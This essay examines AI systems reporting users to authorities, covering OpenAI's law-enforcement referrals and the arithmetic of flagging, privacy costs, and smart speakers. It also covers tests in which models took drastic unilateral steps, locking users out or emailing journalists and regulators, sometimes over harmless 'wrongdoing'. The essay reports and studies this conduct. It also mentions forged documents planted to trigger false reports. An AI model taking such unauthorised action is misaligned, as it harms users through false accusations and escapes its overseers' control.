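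The province is asking a court for changes that a legislature might otherwise make. Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026) reports that the province is demanding that OpenAI end some violent conversations automatically, submit to independent audits and help pay for a new school. Niki Sharma, who was attorney general when the province sued, has since called for stronger AI regulation. In October the attorneys general of eight American states also sued OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

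### Finding 120 people among 1.2 billion

Many people who never hurt anybody type things similar to what the attacker typed, so it was harder for the reviewers to see which account mattered before the attack than it is afterward.

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. Software with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags about 119 of them and 1.2 million other people, so about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The false positive rate is ten times lower than that of the sensor in the first section, but the harm is a thousand times rarer, so precision is about a hundred times lower.

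The 1.2 million would include crime novelists, people who play violent games, people furious with a former boss, and people frightened by violent thoughts they will never act on. Some would be mentally ill. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. An unexpected visit from armed police could be dangerous for someone in that state. OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from those who threaten others. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the chatbot directs suicidal users to helplines, and the company does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

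Human review removes many of the false alarms but takes a lot of work. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million flagged accounts would require 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time employees. Five minutes is also too short to read a long history. The province and the school district say Van Rootselaar's full history contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need two working weeks to read it.

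Software can first look for a pattern across a person's conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains that a message may seem harmless alone, but a series of them can suggest something more worrying. A question about a mall's opening hours is more worrying if the same person asked last week how long police take to arrive there.

Suppose that 80% of the real planners show a worrying pattern over several weeks, compared with 1% of the other flagged users. Reviewers then read the cases that show this pattern, confirming 90% of the real ones and dismissing 99% of the rest. These rates are invented to illustrate how each step reduces the number of cases.

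| Stage | Real planners remaining | Other people remaining | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automated flag | 119 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
| Pattern over several weeks | 95 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Human review | 86 | 120 | 42% |

At half an hour per case, the work would now take about 150 reviewers. But the system misses 34 of the 120 planners, while the single flag missed one. It is also slower, because a pattern takes weeks to appear and some people act within days.

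The last step could easily do worse than this. Reviewers read the same text as the software, so someone who disguises a plan as a short story may deceive both. If ChatGPT did advise Van Rootselaar to disguise a plan as fiction, it suggested the most common innocent explanation for violent writing. Reviewers can't simply dismiss that explanation, because it is true for nearly everyone.

If a needless police visit does a hundredth as much harm as letting an attack go ahead, the threshold formula justifies a referral when the probability of an attack is at least about 1%. The probability is far above this for the people left after review, and just below it for those with only a worrying pattern. Some people would say that a school shooting is much worse than a hundred needless visits. If it is 10,000 times as bad as one visit, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the probability after a single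 flag is almost that high.

That would mean sending police to 1.2 million people every week, which no police force could do. The formula treats each alarm separately, but officers on a needless visit are unavailable for necessary ones, so each false alarm does more harm as the number of false alarms grows. Police would also learn to ignore a company that referred everyone.

### What the filtering costs in privacy

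Both ways of reducing false alarms require someone or something to read private conversations. According to the theory of contextual integrity, what people expected when they wrote them matters most. Someone who told a chatbot about a bad night in March did not expect anyone to compare it with a question they asked about knives in May.

Looking for patterns means keeping and searching a long record for every user, because nobody knows in advance whom the software will flag. But it also protects privacy in one respect, because employees read fewer people's conversations. In the example, they read those of about 12,000 people a week, compared with 1.2 million without the pattern stage. People tend to mind a stranger reading their secrets more than a program scanning them, but hackers, courts and governments could also obtain the record. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work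 within secure systems and must keep what they read confidential, but these rules don't reduce the amount of data stored.

Many people objected when they learned that OpenAI reports some users to the police. Al-Sibai quotes one who complained that the company was calling the police when it should have fixed its product, and a historian of Russia who thought Stalin would have been delighted. The comparison with Stalin is unfair because the system refers very few people, but fear of being reported can still do harm. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may decide not to mention them to a chatbot, which then has no evidence of the risk and no chance to steer him towards help.

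### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, what kinds of threat they concerned, or how many led to an arrest.

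The figure works out at about 15 a week, compared with roughly 200 in the example. Attackers could be rarer than 1 in 10 million, OpenAI's software could find fewer of them, or its reviewers could demand stronger evidence, but one number isn't enough to tell which. The figure is also far smaller than the 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material that the company sent to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Fingerprint matching makes known images of that kind fairly easy to find.

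OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One is about cyberstalking in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly discussed, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral can't be one of those that OpenAI counted for July to September.

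If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, that is a serious complaint, because the replies can change what a user's message means. For example, "And then what would he do to the boy?" might be a question about a character if ChatGPT had just written a chapter of a thriller. Sending the whole exchange would give the police more private material about the suspect, but that material could clear him.

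OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To be useful, each report should state how many accounts staff banned for violence, how many they referred to the police, and in how many cases the police found a real danger. The company could also have outside experts reread a random sample of the banned accounts it did not refer, because Van Rootselaar's was one of them. As with the unflagged fishing vessels, studying only the reported cases cannot show what the system misses.

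The same announcement introduced several milder responses. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs. A needlessly cautious answer does little harm, so these measures make sense at a much lower probability of violence than a call to the police does.

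But they are poor substitutes for one. The June ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT, and it left OpenAI unaware of what she did on her second account. A user whose chat is closed also learns which subjects to avoid.

Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The idea is sensible, but CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, in which ChatGPT's teenage version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

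### Home assistants that overhear violence

At OpenAI, software flags conversations and people decide whether to call the police. A smart speaker or a model with access to email could contact the police itself, which would be faster and would spare users from having an employee read their words.

A smart speaker may already have done so by accident. In July 2017 ABC News reported that a man in New Mexico had threatened his girlfriend with a gun and asked her, "Did you call the sheriffs?" According to the sheriff's office, the speaker mistook the question for a command and dialled the emergency number, and officers came and arrested him. If so, the call may have helped save a life. But Amazon, whose speaker some reports named, said that the device could not make such a call, so it remains unclear what happened.

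A smart speaker designed to recognise violence at home would have a much easier statistical task than a chatbot company looking for mass murderers, because violence at home is far more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million homes have such a speaker and that an assault happens in 1 in 1,000 of them on a given evening. If the speaker detects 90% of the assaults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other homes, it produces about 9,000 real alarms and 99,900 false ones. About 8% of its alarms are real, compared with 0.01% for the chatbot's automated flag. A neighbour who thought there was an 8% chance that a woman was being beaten next door might well go and check.

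A smart speaker can't knock on the door to check on someone, though. The household robot that found a man holding down a child could ask whether it should call for help, but if a speaker asks a woman the same question while a man is hitting her, it also warns him. A silent message to her phone may be no better if he reads her messages.

Calling the police directly can also endanger the victim. Officers may arrive, hear both people say that nothing happened, and leave her alone with a man who now blames her for the call. She may have a plan that a smart speaker can't detect, such as leaving on Friday, when her sister can take the children, and a police visit on Wednesday could ruin it. Many people who support victims believe that the victim should usually control such decisions, because she knows best what the man will do next.

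*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a device to handle conflicts like this one. The program uses sets of arguments to represent the norms of everyone with a stake in the device, such as its manufacturer, its users and the law. It first checks whether the arguments already resolve the dilemma, then whether combining the parties' norms does. If neither does, it applies a rule about whose view should prevail in that context. This is clearer than leaving the choice to a manufacturer's hidden default. But the users in a violent home are not a single party, and the man who bought the speaker and controls its settings may be the one committing the assault.

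The most promising arrangement is one the victim sets up beforehand. She could choose an ordinary phrase, such as a question about tomorrow's bins, that makes a smart speaker quietly call the police or a friend. The device then doesn't have to work out whether it is hearing an assault, a film or a noisy game, and nobody needs to record the household all day. The device would have to store the phrase where her partner can't find it.

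Her phrase can't help a child who has never heard of it, or a woman whose partner has never hit her before. For them, the speaker could respond to a few sounds that suggest immediate danger, such as a gunshot or someone shouting for the police. Even then, it would be better for the speaker to call a trained operator, who can listen for a few seconds before sending anyone. Families should know that the device does this before they buy it. Letting a speaker report its owners in other cases, based on its own interpretation, would require much better evidence of accuracy than anyone has published.

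### Models that reported wrongdoing unasked

Anthropic's safety report for its Claude Opus 4 model, released in May 2025, described tests in which the model worked as an agent with access to a command line. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and its instructions told it to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found signs that a company had falsified safety data from a drug trial, and it emailed American regulators.

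All of this happened in artificial tests with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. Anthropic wrote that such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but that it could go wrong if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged a range of realistic misconduct and measured how often models reported it to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while making the task more complicated or giving the model more tools and a detailed workflow lowered it.

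None of these influences concerns the severity of the misconduct or the strength of the evidence. Some of this is understandable, since a person with a clear procedure for raising a problem is also less likely to phone a newspaper. But the effect of a harder task is worrying, because a heavy workload is no reason to ignore a crime. The recall coordinator at Ford had similarly stopped responding to the photographs in front of him.

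Anthropic found a plainer error when it tested 14 leading models with Petri, an auditing program released in October 2025. Petri put the models in fictional organisations where they came across apparent wrongdoing. In some versions, the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets, but models sometimes still tried to report it. Anthropic suggested that they may have been following the pattern of a story about corruption more than trying to prevent harm. A memo telling staff to keep quiet about ocean dumping looks like evidence of a crime, and the models seem to have responded to the secrecy without checking what was being dumped.

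These results cover models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising harmless cases. The tests can't show how often a model would make the same mistake in ordinary use, where few people tell it to act boldly.

### Why Anthropic asks Claude not to report

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once a model has exhausted its other options. But for now Anthropic asks Claude to more or less rule this out unless someone has authorised it, because it does not think the model's judgement is good enough and mistakes could be serious.

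One reason it gives for caution is that the model often has only part of the relevant information. An agent that finds a folder of altered trial results can't ask colleagues about it or take a week to consider it. The folder might come from a training exercise, or the company's lawyers might have already reported the matter.

People may also deceive the model. Someone who wanted to harm a rival could plant forged documents where a model would find them and report the rival. The same trick could fool a human accountant, but with a model, the forger can first test a hundred versions on his own copy and use the one that works best.

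The third reason is that its errors would repeat. All copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy mistakes a certain kind of document for fraud, the others will tend to do the same. A clerk with poor judgement might make one false accusation in a career, but a model with hundreds of millions of users would make thousands even at a very low error rate. Each accusation would also seem more neutral to the authorities than it was, because it came from a machine.

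The constitution says that this restraint departs from what an exemplary professional would do, and that society has not yet prepared for models that report people. No agency has an established way to question a model about what it saw, and nobody can prosecute it for lying.

### The people whom silence harms

The reasons for restraint concern the people a false report would hurt. Failing to report also hurts people, but they are harder to count because no one records the warnings a machine did not give. Patients may take a drug whose safety data the company falsified, or a woman may die in a room where a device with a working microphone does not call for help. At Tumbler Ridge, eight people died after a company had read what the killer wrote and had not told the police.

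Repetition also makes silence more harmful. If every copy of a model stays quiet about a certain kind of abuse, every victim of that abuse goes without its help. Scale alone is therefore not a reason for restraint. It matters whether the model makes more harmful mistakes when it reports or when it stays quiet, and the tests with clean water and sugar are a reason to think that in 2025 it made more harmful mistakes when it reported.

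Partial knowledge is not always a reason to wait. A neighbour who hears screaming through a wall knows very little, but most people would want her to call the police anyway. Her call doesn't settle what happened, because officers will investigate. But the police can ask her what she heard, they receive only one call from her, and she will be in trouble if she made it up. A model's report would need similar safeguards to deserve the same trust.

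The strongest objection to restraint is that the usual alternatives to reporting fail in the worst cases. A model can tell the user that something looks wrong or refuse to continue, which works well if the user is an honest employee who had not noticed the problem. But a user who is committing fraud can ignore the warning and finish the job with a different model.

Someone outside the conversation therefore has to be able to receive the warning. The company that runs the model is the obvious choice, because it can have people look for an innocent explanation, ask for more records and take responsibility for the decision. When the model suspects fraud, this seems clearly better than letting it write to a regulator, because a day or two of checking usually does much less harm than a false accusation. When someone's life is threatened, there is less time, so the model should urge the user to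 call for help, offer to place the call if it can, and send its warning to a reviewer who is on duty.

Reviewers can fail too, as OpenAI's did. But OpenAI could rewrite its criteria afterwards, and the families can ask a court to examine who decided what. If the model had decided alone, the families would have no notes of a disagreement between employees to request. Anthropic's restraint is therefore reasonable if the people who receive the flags have time to read them and the authority to call the police even when doing so could embarrass the company.
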